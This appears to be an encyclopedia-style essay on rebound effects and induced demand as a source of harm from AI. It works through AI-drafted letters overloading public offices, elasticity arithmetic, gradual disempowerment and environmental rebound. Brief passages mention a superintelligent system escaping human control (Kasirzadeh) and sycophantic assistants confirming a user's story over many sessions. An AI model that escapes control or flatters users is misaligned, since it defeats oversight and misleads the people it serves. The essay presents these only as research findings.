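# Rebound effects and induced demand as a source of harm from AI

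## What rebound effects and induced demand are

A rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that is lost because people use something more once it becomes more efficient. Induced demand is use that would not have occurred without new capacity or a lower cost. Energy economists mostly use the first term and transport planners the second, but both study how people do more of something when it becomes cheaper or easier. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes many things cheaper and easier, especially writing. Much of the extra use is welcome, but some of it cancels a saving that somebody was counting on or overloads something that people share. This can happen even when nobody misuses the technology.

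One example comes from the offices of British members of Parliament, each of which has a few caseworkers who read constituents' messages and take up their problems. A senior caseworker in one office said that AI-written letters were rare in 2024 but now arrive in large numbers, according to iFeng's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian. About half of the emails the office receives involve AI to some degree, and cases take noticeably longer. The GMB, a union that represents MPs' staff, says caseloads in some offices have doubled or more. A constituent can produce such a letter in a few minutes, but the staff of British public bodies need far longer to check and answer it, and they have had no extra budget for the work, as TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026.

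Someone with a real grievance might ask a chatbot to set it out clearly in a letter, read the draft and send it. The Ombudsman of Western Australia, who handles complaints about public bodies, advises agencies in *AI in complaints* that AI helps vulnerable people put a complaint into words and can make it easier for agencies to understand. A safety check on that conversation would find nothing to stop. The system has interaction-level safety, meaning that each use is acceptable when judged alone. The caseworker's growing pile of letters is an aggregate harm, one that appears only when many acceptable uses add up.

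Some real AI-drafted requests misquote the law, as the UK's information regulator, the ICO, noted in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), and others cite foreign precedents or invented facts. Better models could remove these faults from individual requests, but the volume of requests would remain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand on public services, in 11 jurisdictions, that officials or other reputable sources attribute to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, though a few involved fraud or organised campaigns.

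### Measuring a rebound

The standard measure compares the saving that arrived with the saving that engineers had calculated on the assumption that nobody would change their habits:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a more efficient engine is expected to cut a driver's fuel use by 5% but cuts it by only 2%, the rebound is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. The driver has offset the other three percentage points by driving farther or faster.

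That extra driving is the direct rebound, meaning more use of the thing that was improved. The driver may also spend some of the money saved on a flight, which burns fuel too. This is the indirect rebound, meaning more use of other things bought with the savings. Beyond the household, cheaper haulage lowers the price of goods, some firms expand, and the whole economy may grow a little faster and use more energy. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of all these responses. It is the most important figure for a resource like oil and the hardest to estimate. Researchers can observe how far people drive, but they have to model how much energy the whole economy would have used if engines had not improved.

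A rebound above 100% means that greater efficiency raised total consumption. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

The size of the direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Economists often write it with a minus sign because price and use move in opposite directions, but a positive number is easier to follow. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, so that each unit of service, such as a kilometre driven or a page drafted, needs only 1/g of the resource it needed before. Suppose also that the price of the service falls to 1/g of the old price and that the elasticity e stays constant. Use of the service then grows by the factor g^e. Total resource use is the amount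 of service multiplied by the resource in each unit, so it changes by the factor g^e ÷ g, which is g^(e − 1).

With g = 2, the expected saving is 50%. If e is 0.3, people use 23% more of the service, and resource use falls by 38% instead of 50%. The rebound is 1 − 38/50, about 23%. If e is 1.1, use of the service more than doubles and resource use rises by 7%. That is backfire. The same arithmetic for a tenfold gain gives a wider spread:

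| Elasticity (e) | Resource use, g = 2 | Rebound, g = 2 | Resource use, g = 10 | Rebound, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0% | −90% | 0% |
| 0.3 | −38% | 23% | −80% | 11% |
| 1 | no change | 100% | no change | 100% |
| 1.1 | +7% | 114% | +26% | 129% |

When e is below 1, an efficiency gain reduces total resource consumption, and a larger gain reduces it more, but when e is above 1, every further gain increases consumption. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, also define the paradox as a long-run price elasticity above 1. They split the response into two parts: existing users consume more, and new users and applications appear. The second part can take many years. Electricity was first used largely for lighting, but later uses have far exceeded lighting. An elasticity measured in the first year after a price cut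 may therefore be much too low.

The formula can also overstate the rebound, because the price of a service rarely falls in proportion to the gain in efficiency. If fuel makes up a third of the cost of driving, an engine that halves fuel use lowers the cost of a kilometre by only a sixth. With the same elasticity of 0.3, the rebound is then about 6% rather than 23%.

### Whose resource is it?

Price here means whatever a user has to give up, and money may be the smallest part of it. Writing to an MP never cost more than a stamp, but it used to take an evening. Schmitz and colleagues use an established division of the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, complying with them, and the emotional toll of repeated contact with a bureaucracy. AI can reduce all three. Lower effort increased demand well before chatbots existed. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city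 services, reports rose by 33%.

The formula also applies to letters to MPs if effort takes the place of price. Suppose, for illustration, that a letter used to take two hours and now takes ten minutes, so that g is 12, and that the elasticity is again a modest 0.3. The number of letters rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or a little more than two, while the total time constituents spend writing falls by 82%. By the standard measure this is a large saving, with a rebound of about 10%.

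The caseworkers receive twice as many letters, and nothing has made reading any faster. Their load grows by a factor of g^e rather than g^(e − 1), so it rises at any elasticity above zero. It rises further if the letters also get longer. iFeng reports that, according to an organisation of lawyers in British local government, most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and the longest known one is about 200 pages. A rebound calculation covers the resource that became more efficient to use, here the writer's time, and leaves out the reader's time. A technology can therefore place a heavy burden on other people without any backfire, even when the rebound is very small.

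### When extra use does harm

Greater use is not harmful in itself. When people insulate their homes and then heat them properly for the first time, that is a rebound, and they benefit from it. Schmitz and colleagues write that increased demand for public services is "not in itself harmful", but that agencies often cannot meet it. Extra use leaves people worse off overall only when there is also an external cost, a fixed capacity, or the loss of an alternative that people would have wanted to keep.

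An external cost is a cost of use that falls on people other than the user and is not included in the price, such as exhaust fumes or, here, the caseworker's time. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to read and answer a letter. When writing a letter took two hours, people wrote only if a reply was worth more than two hours of their time. Now that it takes ten minutes, many more people write. Someone who values a reply at 25 minutes gains 15 minutes but uses 30 minutes of the caseworker's time, so that letter is wasteful. Someone who values a reply at 90 minutes gains 80 for the same 30 minutes of work, so that letter is worthwhile. The old barrier kept out both. Whether easier drafting does net harm depends on how many letters of each kind there are, which an elasticity does not measure. The old barrier was also a poor filter because two hours of writing is a much greater obstacle for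 someone who struggles with formal prose.

A fixed capacity is a shared resource, such as road space or judges' time, that does not grow when demand does. The delay that its users impose on each other is also an external cost, but it deserves separate treatment because congestion is close to nothing until use nears the limit and then climbs steeply, whereas pollution grows with each unit of use. Suppose an office can answer 100 letters a week and receives 90. If AI raises the number to 95, hardly anyone notices. If AI raises it to 120, 20 letters a week go unanswered. After fifty weeks the backlog is 1,000 letters, or ten weeks' work, and people who write without AI wait as long as everyone else.

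Many public services have little spare capacity. Schmitz and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets, inefficiency and legal duties to keep overheads low. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, adds that modern states have many processes that are hard to use, often on purpose, and that this difficulty keeps demand down. Officials could plan for a small number of users because the difficulty put off the rest.

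A planning dispute in Sydney shows how quickly the volume of public submissions can jump. The City of Sydney refused to extend the operating approval for Hyper Karting, an electric go-kart track on the fifth level of a car park, because of the parking spaces it takes up, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back*. The operators appealed to their followers on social media. With the help of AI, supporters sent in 3,682 submissions, against a previous council record of 800, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026). The operators put the total at 345,000 words, or 45 days of reading for council staff. The 45-day figure seems high, because reading that much text at an ordinary 250 words a minute takes about 23 hours, so the estimate would have to include a good deal of logging and summarising.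 The submissions averaged 94 words. They were short notes of support that any resident might reasonably send, and a social media campaign without AI could have produced many of them too.

The loss of an alternative is slower and harder to see. Each person who switches from the bus to a car makes a sensible choice, but as passengers leave, the bus company cuts the service and the remaining passengers lose it. This counts as harm only if they would have wanted to keep it; few people miss the telegram, for example. With AI, the alternative at risk may be a human skill. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. People may also lose an institution or a way of reaching one. iFeng reports that some British public bodies have responded to the flood of long letters with word limits or fixed templates, which also restrict people who have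 never used a chatbot. In 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by adding some kind of friction, which the researchers note deters poorer and less digitally literate people most.

Pollution and electricity use mainly test for harm through external costs. Roads and courts test for harm through fixed capacity, and human skills test for harm through the loss of alternatives. A single technology can cause harm in all three ways at once, as the car did.

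### Induced demand and demand that grows anyway

Use of AI is rising fast, and so is the load on many of the systems it affects, but only part of that growth is induced demand. The definition compares actual demand with what demand would have been if capacity had not grown or the cost had not fallen, which nobody can observe. Demand also grows for other reasons. Traffic rises with population and income whether or not anyone widens a road, and complaints to a council rise when the council gets worse.

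Public records requests in Albuquerque, New Mexico, may be an example of induced demand. The city spends nearly $2 million a year on its public records division, which has 30 full-time staff. A local news site, nm.news, quotes an official there as saying, "The more people we add, the more requests we get." Extra staff could plausibly lead to more requests by shortening the wait, since some people don't bother to file when the wait is long. But much of the workload comes from content creators in other states requesting raw video, and their demand for footage may have grown for other reasons. If the city hires staff because requests are rising, both will increase even if the extra staff don't lead to more requests.

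The evidence on AI has the same weakness. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, according to iFeng, but the previous peak was only 5% lower, and an increase that small could have happened without chatbots. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases collected by Schmitz and colleagues, and so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But requests to some of the services in their data were already rising before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and they make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused.

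A demand curve shows how much people would use at each price. When only the price falls, people move along the curve, and the extra use is induced demand in the strict sense. When the thing itself becomes more useful, the whole curve shifts, and people use more at the same price. This distinction, which Schmitz and colleagues make for public services, matters more for AI than for roads. AI can lower the cost of making a claim, which is a movement along the curve. It can also shift the curve by raising what the claimant expects to get, for instance by making the case more persuasive or by gathering every document that supports a larger payment, as a good tax accountant does.

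Narayanan and Pace build the difference into a model of buyers who choose between human work and AI work. They use a number, σ, for how readily buyers will accept one in place of the other. If p is the price of AI work relative to human work, and α is the weight that buyers give to AI work, the share of spending that goes to AI is

α·p^(1 − σ) ÷ [(1 − α) + α·p^(1 − σ)]

If α is one half and AI costs a tenth as much as a person, AI takes 24% of spending when σ is 0.5, meaning that it is a poor substitute, and 91% at the same price when σ is 2. In this model, a cheap but inadequate AI never captures the market, however far its price falls. Narayanan and Pace assume that σ rises as developers use more computing power, but they do not measure it. The assumption seems reasonable, since people do ignore free tools until they become good.

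A researcher who ignores the shift can get the rebound badly wrong. Companies sell the use of language models by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Suppose that the energy behind each token halves, the price halves with it, and the number of tokens triples, so total energy use rises by half. Suppose also that models improved over the same period, and that the improvement alone would have doubled use at the old price. The fall in price then accounts only for the step from double to triple, a factor of 1.5, so the elasticity is about 0.6 and the rebound is 50%. A researcher who attributed the whole tripling to the price would calculate an elasticity of about 1.6 and wrongly conclude that the efficiency gain had backfired. Energy use would have doubled without the gain, so the gain saved a quarter of the energy that people would otherwise have used, even though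 the total rose.

The two causes are hard to separate. A developer can use an efficiency gain to lower prices or to offer a larger and better model at the old price, and in the second case the efficiency gain itself shifts the demand curve. Statistics on prices and tokens will not show which happened. The load on the power station or the caseworker depends on total use, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for predicting future growth, because if better models are driving most of it, use will keep rising even after prices stop falling.

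## The view that harmless AI uses can add up to harm

People who study AI risk usually look for misuse or for systems that behave in ways nobody intended. The caseworkers' growing pile of letters mostly involves neither. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed treating risks like this as structural. A structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people act, including what they can do, what they know and what they stand to gain. It can arise even when the technology works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it.

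Their main illustration is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. This helped turn a crisis of largely defensive moves into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war without any malfunction or sabotage.

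One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask what would change if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and better policing might stop a criminal. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a change in one agent's behaviour leaves a structural risk basically unchanged. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. If one constituent stops using a chatbot and writes by hand, the queue at the MP's office stays about as long.

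### The argument in steps

Later writers have tried to explain how AI might make the slope steeper. Put together, their case runs like this:

1. A use of AI can be acceptable when judged alone. The user wants it, the system does what the user asked, and any cost to other people is too small to matter.
2. AI makes many actions so cheap, and replaces people in so many tasks, that the total amount of such use grows a great deal.
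3. Some things that people share keep working only while total use stays under a limit, or while enough people take part.
4. Growing use of AI will push some of these things past that point before anyone adapts them.
5. No single user or company can prevent this by holding back, and most have reasons not to.
6. Developers and regulators judge safety mainly by testing systems and outputs one at a time, and such tests do not register total use.

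On this view, AI that is safe in each single use can do serious harm in total, and the people responsible for safety may not notice.

Premise 1 mainly describes the kind of use in question. Premises 2 to 5 are empirical, and so is the statement in premise 6 about current practice. Whether a test of single outputs could ever measure total use is a logical question. The argument depends most on premise 4, because even if people used AI a hundred times more than today, public services would not be overloaded if they expanded or changed their procedures in time.

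Office email is an older case in which use grew far beyond what anyone needed. Cal Newport, who writes about work and technology, points out on his blog that email and Slack made messages much easier to send. Demand for fast replies grew sharply, and the average knowledge worker is now interrupted once every two minutes. Hardly any single message causes the problem, and one person who stops sending messages still receives everybody else's. Offices kept functioning, though, so passing a limit can cause a lasting nuisance and nothing worse.

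Competition is the usual reason for thinking that nobody will hold back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. A firm deciding whether to automate more slowly than its rivals faces the same pressure, although the Uber case was an accident rather than a harmless use.

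### From small effects to a large one

Small effects can add up, as greenhouse gases do. Kasirzadeh (2024) uses this comparison in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* to distinguish two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that escapes human control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

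In her account, the harms interact as well as add up. A disruption starts in one part of society, such as the labour market, and spreads to others that depend on it, such as politics. Some of the effects feed back and make the original disruption worse. Each part also becomes less able to recover, so a shock that society would once have absorbed can now make several parts fail together.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries too distrustful to cooperate end up at war.

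Much of what goes wrong in this story is crime or abuse, including bioterrorism, propaganda and the cyberattack itself. The story therefore supports the claim that small harms can add up to a catastrophe, which is easier to accept than the claim that harmless uses can add up to harm. The point about resilience does apply to harmless uses, because a public office already at its limit with ordinary letters has no spare capacity for an emergency.

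Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the same worry from the perspective of technical safety research. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can form a group that behaves badly, and that a well-behaved group can still do damage once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives. On this view, even perfectly aligning each system would not solve the caseworkers' problem.

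### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to people's influence over economies, states and cultures. They think these institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep them reasonably educated and willing. They argue that this dependence may matter more than voting, but that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

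In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most households get the money they spend from work. If firms replaced most of their workers with cheaper AI and nothing made up for the lost wages, households would lose income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Governments would begin to rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to fund schools or listen to voters.

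The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens more easily because it depends less on their taxes. This link is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

Each use of AI can make sense for whoever adopts it. A firm automates its accounts to save money, and a tax office automates its audits to catch more errors. Kulveit and colleagues state that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals. The obvious remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state shares out AI profits among people who no longer work, they keep an income but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

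The mildest outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers think this could plausibly end in extinction. It could happen without any queues or shortages along the way. As with the bus service, the harm is the loss of an alternative, in this case a society that cannot run without its members.

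### The environmental version

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) question some technology researchers' expectation that AI's use of resources will level off as chips, models and data centres become more efficient. They argue that cheaper computation may lead to more computation, and give sales of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as an example of direct rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the chips had become more efficient.

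These figures show growth, but they don't show a rebound, since buyers may have wanted more chips mainly because AI models had improved.

AI can also cause rebounds in the use of things it makes more efficient. Software that plans delivery routes reduces the fuel each van uses and shortens delivery times, which may encourage people to order so often that the vans drive farther in total. Targeted advertising helps shoppers find what they need but also pushes them to buy things they don't. Measurements of a data centre's electricity use would not include any of this extra consumption.

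Indirect effects can also be good for the environment. Luccioni and colleagues mention that technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power make new projects less risky to build, and that other users of the grid benefit. They also cite Arora and colleagues (2021), who used Google's data and found that AI-assisted navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%. It is therefore unclear whether the total effect is good or bad, and Luccioni and colleagues reject "net positive or net negative" as an inadequate framing.

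*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, goes further. It defines systemic environmental risks as harms that arise mainly from AI's integration into society, the economy and infrastructure, rather than from the resources AI itself uses. Its clearest industrial example of a rebound is Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite significant efficiency gains, because those gains stimulated new uses. This is better evidence than chip shipments because it connects the new uses to the efficiency gains, but it doesn't show how much demand would have risen without them.

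Schön and colleagues call rebound one of the most empirically supported mechanisms of systemic risk, but they treat "rebound effect" and "Jevons' paradox" as synonyms. The difference matters because a rebound can leave most of a saving in place, so evidence that rebounds are common does not show that efficiency makes matters worse.

### Why a test of single outputs cannot detect the harm

Suppose a tester reads AI-drafted letters to an MP and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. As before, the MP's office can answer 100 letters a week, so it keeps up in a week with 95 letters and falls behind in a week with 120. The letters in both weeks could be equally polite, accurate and justified, so they would all get the same mark.

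The mark depends only on what is in the letter, and no letter contains the week's total or the office's capacity, so no scoring rule of this kind can distinguish the two weeks. Reading a million letters would show what share are bad, but not how many reach a particular office or how many people work there. An AI company could count the letters its own model drafts, but it wouldn't know about its competitors' letters or the office's staffing.

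The argument has limits. Output tests remain the right tool for rare failures. If one letter in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, a tester can estimate that rate and multiply it by the number of letters, and Großmann notes that even rare failures can accumulate into substantial risk at large scale. Multiplication also works for costs that grow steadily with use, such as electricity. An engineer can measure the electricity behind one reply and multiply by the number of replies. What goes wrong there is the use of a pass mark, because a cost too small to fail any single reply may still be large after billions of them. For congestion, multiplication fails as well, because the cost of one more letter depends on how close the office already is to its limit.

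Comparisons of carbon emissions have a similar gap. Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), whom Luccioni and colleagues quote, estimated that AI emits between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than a human writer, but they say their analysis does not account for rebound effects. If AI took over all writing, then on the lower figure emissions would rise only if people produced more than 130 times as many pages as before, and a per-page estimate cannot show whether they will.

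Harm can also build up within one person's use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the user accepts, until other views become harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Testers could catch this harm by following the same user for months. They would not find an overloaded office this way, because each person may have written to it only once.

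Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook harm of this sort:

- **Salience.** An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing comparable to look at.
- **Attribution.** If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.
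- **Measurement.** A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score. A study of people has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and its average may conceal a small group who were harmed.

Harms to institutions and to the environment are just as hard to attribute. Schön and colleagues use Falk and colleagues' (2024) term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of assigning a total impact to any one model, company or application, even when researchers can estimate that total. The difficulty lets each company plausibly deny responsibility and makes targeted regulation harder.

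### Weak and strong versions

The weakest version of the view is that some harm goes unmeasured because developers test outputs one at a time. Supporting it requires only the arithmetic of the two weeks and a real case, and the flood of letters to British public bodies may already be such a case. Li and colleagues defend a similarly modest version. They do not rank accumulative risks above existential threats or assume that the two are equally severe.

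A stronger version holds that AI will overload particular institutions, or cancel particular savings, badly enough to outweigh the benefits. This depends on quantities, so it could hold for courts but not for electricity. The strongest version holds that society as a whole will lose control of its future, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Evidence for unmeasured harm lends little support to this version, because many institutions would have to fail at about the same time and attempts to repair them would have to keep failing for years.

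Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that reinforces the risks but leave out feedback that would slow them. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. The word limits that British public bodies have placed on complaints are a small example of this. Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, and expects serious social conflict over AI, with reversals and sudden shifts that a gradual scenario leaves out.

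The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the trend and coordinate to stop it. They see reason to doubt this because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries within a general decline. The main disagreement is over whether people will still have enough leverage when they decide to resist. In every earlier upheaval, states and employers still needed people, so past cases neither directly support the strong version of the view nor easily refute it.

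### Mechanisms without measurements

The most common objection, which applies to nearly all of these works, is that they describe how harm could come about but rarely measure how much has occurred. Their authors largely concede this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the impact of technological change very hard to predict. Schön and colleagues rely on a narrative review and six interviews, which they present as illustrations rather than evidence of how common the harms are. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there are often no external reference points for judging how well a whole society serves its members. They instead propose indicators such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation.

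Kasirzadeh considers the objection that cumulative effects may be impossible to track or predict. She replies that the model's complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies really work, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. This answers only part of the objection, because a more realistic model is not more useful if nobody can check it. She acknowledges that researchers still have to validate such models against historical data and experiments.

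Li and colleagues have a better reply, which is that they are identifying mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that repeated use of AI is harmful, and that difficulty in detecting a risk is not evidence that the risk is absent. That is correct, though the difficulty is not evidence for the risk either. They also respond to the complaint that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products. They say the evidence required should depend on the tool's role, so a tool for one isolated task needs less study than a personal adviser that people consult for years.

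Existing measurements are mixed. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (2025), which found no significant effects of the types of chatbot and conversation it compared. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the study did not randomise the amount of use, so the extra use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that three weeks with a sycophantic AI, one that agrees with its users too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions.

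On the environmental side, Luccioni and colleagues accept that Jevons' paradox explains less when a technology spreads through many sectors at once, because growth, habits and policy all change along with efficiency. They also recall that during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s, analysts projected steep growth in the electricity use of information technology that did not materialise. Koomey and Masanet (2021) blame poor data and flawed methods that did not account for how much more efficient data centres would become. Luccioni and colleagues reply that AI need not follow the same course, and they ask technology companies for the detailed data that would settle the question.

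## The views that extra use is a benefit or is limited

Two groups doubt that growing use of AI will do much harm overall, but they disagree about demand. Technology executives, investors and some economists expect people to use far more AI as it gets cheaper, and welcome this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect use to spread slowly enough for society to adjust. A related argument is that people will run out of time, money or uses for AI.

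### Nadella's reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the American AI industry with models that were much cheaper to run. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, DeepSeek planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude, and investors sold shares in AI companies, especially the chip maker Nvidia. If each task needed less computing, the industry might need fewer chips.

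On January 27, 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Bank of America made a similar prediction about businesses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same year that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. Both men's companies sell AI, and Nadella was about to face questions from investors about Microsoft's spending on it.

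AI use can rise sharply without a Jevons paradox. If the price falls tenfold and the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, people use more than six times as much AI but spend 37% less on it in total. A price cut raises sellers' revenue only if the elasticity is above 1.

Rajesh Narayanan (not Arvind) and Pace suspect that executives hope for more than Jevons' paradox. They argue that the industry's statements and huge investments point to AI taking a growing share of all spending, including money that now pays for human work. They think talk of Jevons could be a "sleight-of-hand", a more palatable way to signal that AI will displace workers. They cannot show that anyone intended this, but they are right that the two claims differ, because AI could pass the test for Jevons' paradox and still take little work from people.

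The investors' version comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and so gains if demand keeps growing. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* uses 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. The price of a token fell to about a third of its February level while use quintupled. At face value, that implies an elasticity of about 1.5, although models also improved over those months.

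The article is more cautious than its title. It concedes that looking at a chart does not establish a correlation, and it reports that growth in Google's token use slowed from a doubling in one quarter of 2025 to 33% in the next. It also compares AI with the American shale boom, in which wells earned a great deal at first and much less later, and many investors lost money. a16z hopes that AI will avoid this through uses that nobody can yet name, much as a nineteenth-century oil producer could not have imagined plastics. But the article is about whether the investment will pay off. Strong demand would make it pay off and would also put more load on power grids and public offices.

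### Why people usually gain from a rebound

Economists who study rebound have a more general reason to welcome extra use. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, treat it as an ordinary response to a lower price. Someone who runs a more efficient air conditioner for longer does so because the extra cooling is worth more to them than it costs. Society loses only if the external costs, such as pollution from a power station, are larger than the user's gain. This argument applies whether the response is weak or strong, and they find little support for backfire.

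However, the gain from extra use can be small. Suppose the cost of driving a kilometre falls from 10 cents to 9. Drivers save a cent on every kilometre they were already driving. They gain only about half a cent on average from each extra kilometre, because they would already have driven any kilometre worth more than 10 cents to them. If each kilometre also imposes 5 cents of congestion and accident risk on other people, the extra driving does about ten times as much harm as good.

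In *An empirical analysis of the welfare implications of the direct rebound effect*, Alfawzan and Gasim (2019) estimated how much farther people in 100 countries would drive if cars became 10% more efficient at no cost. They compared the drivers' gain with estimates of pollution, greenhouse gases, congestion and accidents for 2010. They also counted the effect on governments, which tax the extra fuel in some countries and subsidise it in others.

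In most countries the extra driving did more harm than good. For each dollar of harm, it produced about 20 cents of benefit in the United States, 90 cents in Britain and almost nothing in Saudi Arabia, where petrol was very cheap. In Italy the benefits were slightly larger than the harm. The elasticity hardly changed these ratios, because a stronger response increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. When Alfawzan and Gasim left out congestion and accidents, the benefits exceeded the harm in most countries.

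The more efficient car was usually still worth having, since the savings on existing driving outweighed the net harm from the extra driving. The estimates may also overstate that harm, because they leave out benefits such as access to better jobs farther away. But they show that the welfare argument can fail for an ordinary product at any elasticity, mainly because of crowding and danger on the roads.

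Letters to MPs give a closer result. In the earlier illustration, where AI cuts the writing time from two hours to ten minutes and the elasticity is 0.3, the extra letters are worth an average of 38 minutes of their writers' time. Each takes ten minutes to write, so the writer gains about 28 minutes, but a caseworker spends 30 minutes answering it. The extra letters therefore do slightly more harm than good. The change as a whole is still a large gain, because people who would have written anyway save 110 minutes each. This holds only while the office has spare capacity.

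The gain is larger than in the driving example because the price falls much further, which supports the optimists' view. AI lets people do things that were far too expensive before, such as preparing a legal claim without a lawyer, some of which are worth a great deal to them. But a fuel tax makes drivers pay for part of the harm they do, whereas AI users don't pay for the caseworkers' time they take up.

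The welfare argument also relies on the inference that people who choose to use something gain from it. In a contest, this can be true of each person but not of the group. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to file twice as many documents, the other side has good reason to do the same, and both may end up with more to read and no advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect this in law and scientific research, where competition is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race and bring society little value.

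### Employment and the shape of demand

For workers, a large rebound can be good news. James Bessen of Boston University set out to explain why automation in some industries created jobs for decades and then destroyed them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from output per worker, A. If competition makes prices fall in step with productivity and wages stay the same, the price of cloth is proportional to 1/A. The number of workers the industry needs is the amount of cloth people buy divided by A. When productivity rises by 1%, employment therefore changes by about

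(e − 1)%

where e is the price elasticity of demand. This is the earlier formula for total resource use with labour as the resource, so what an energy economist calls backfire is job growth here.

Bessen adds a reason why e would change. People have many possible uses for cloth and value each one differently. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are still too expensive, so a price cut makes many more worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly every use, a further cut increases use very little.

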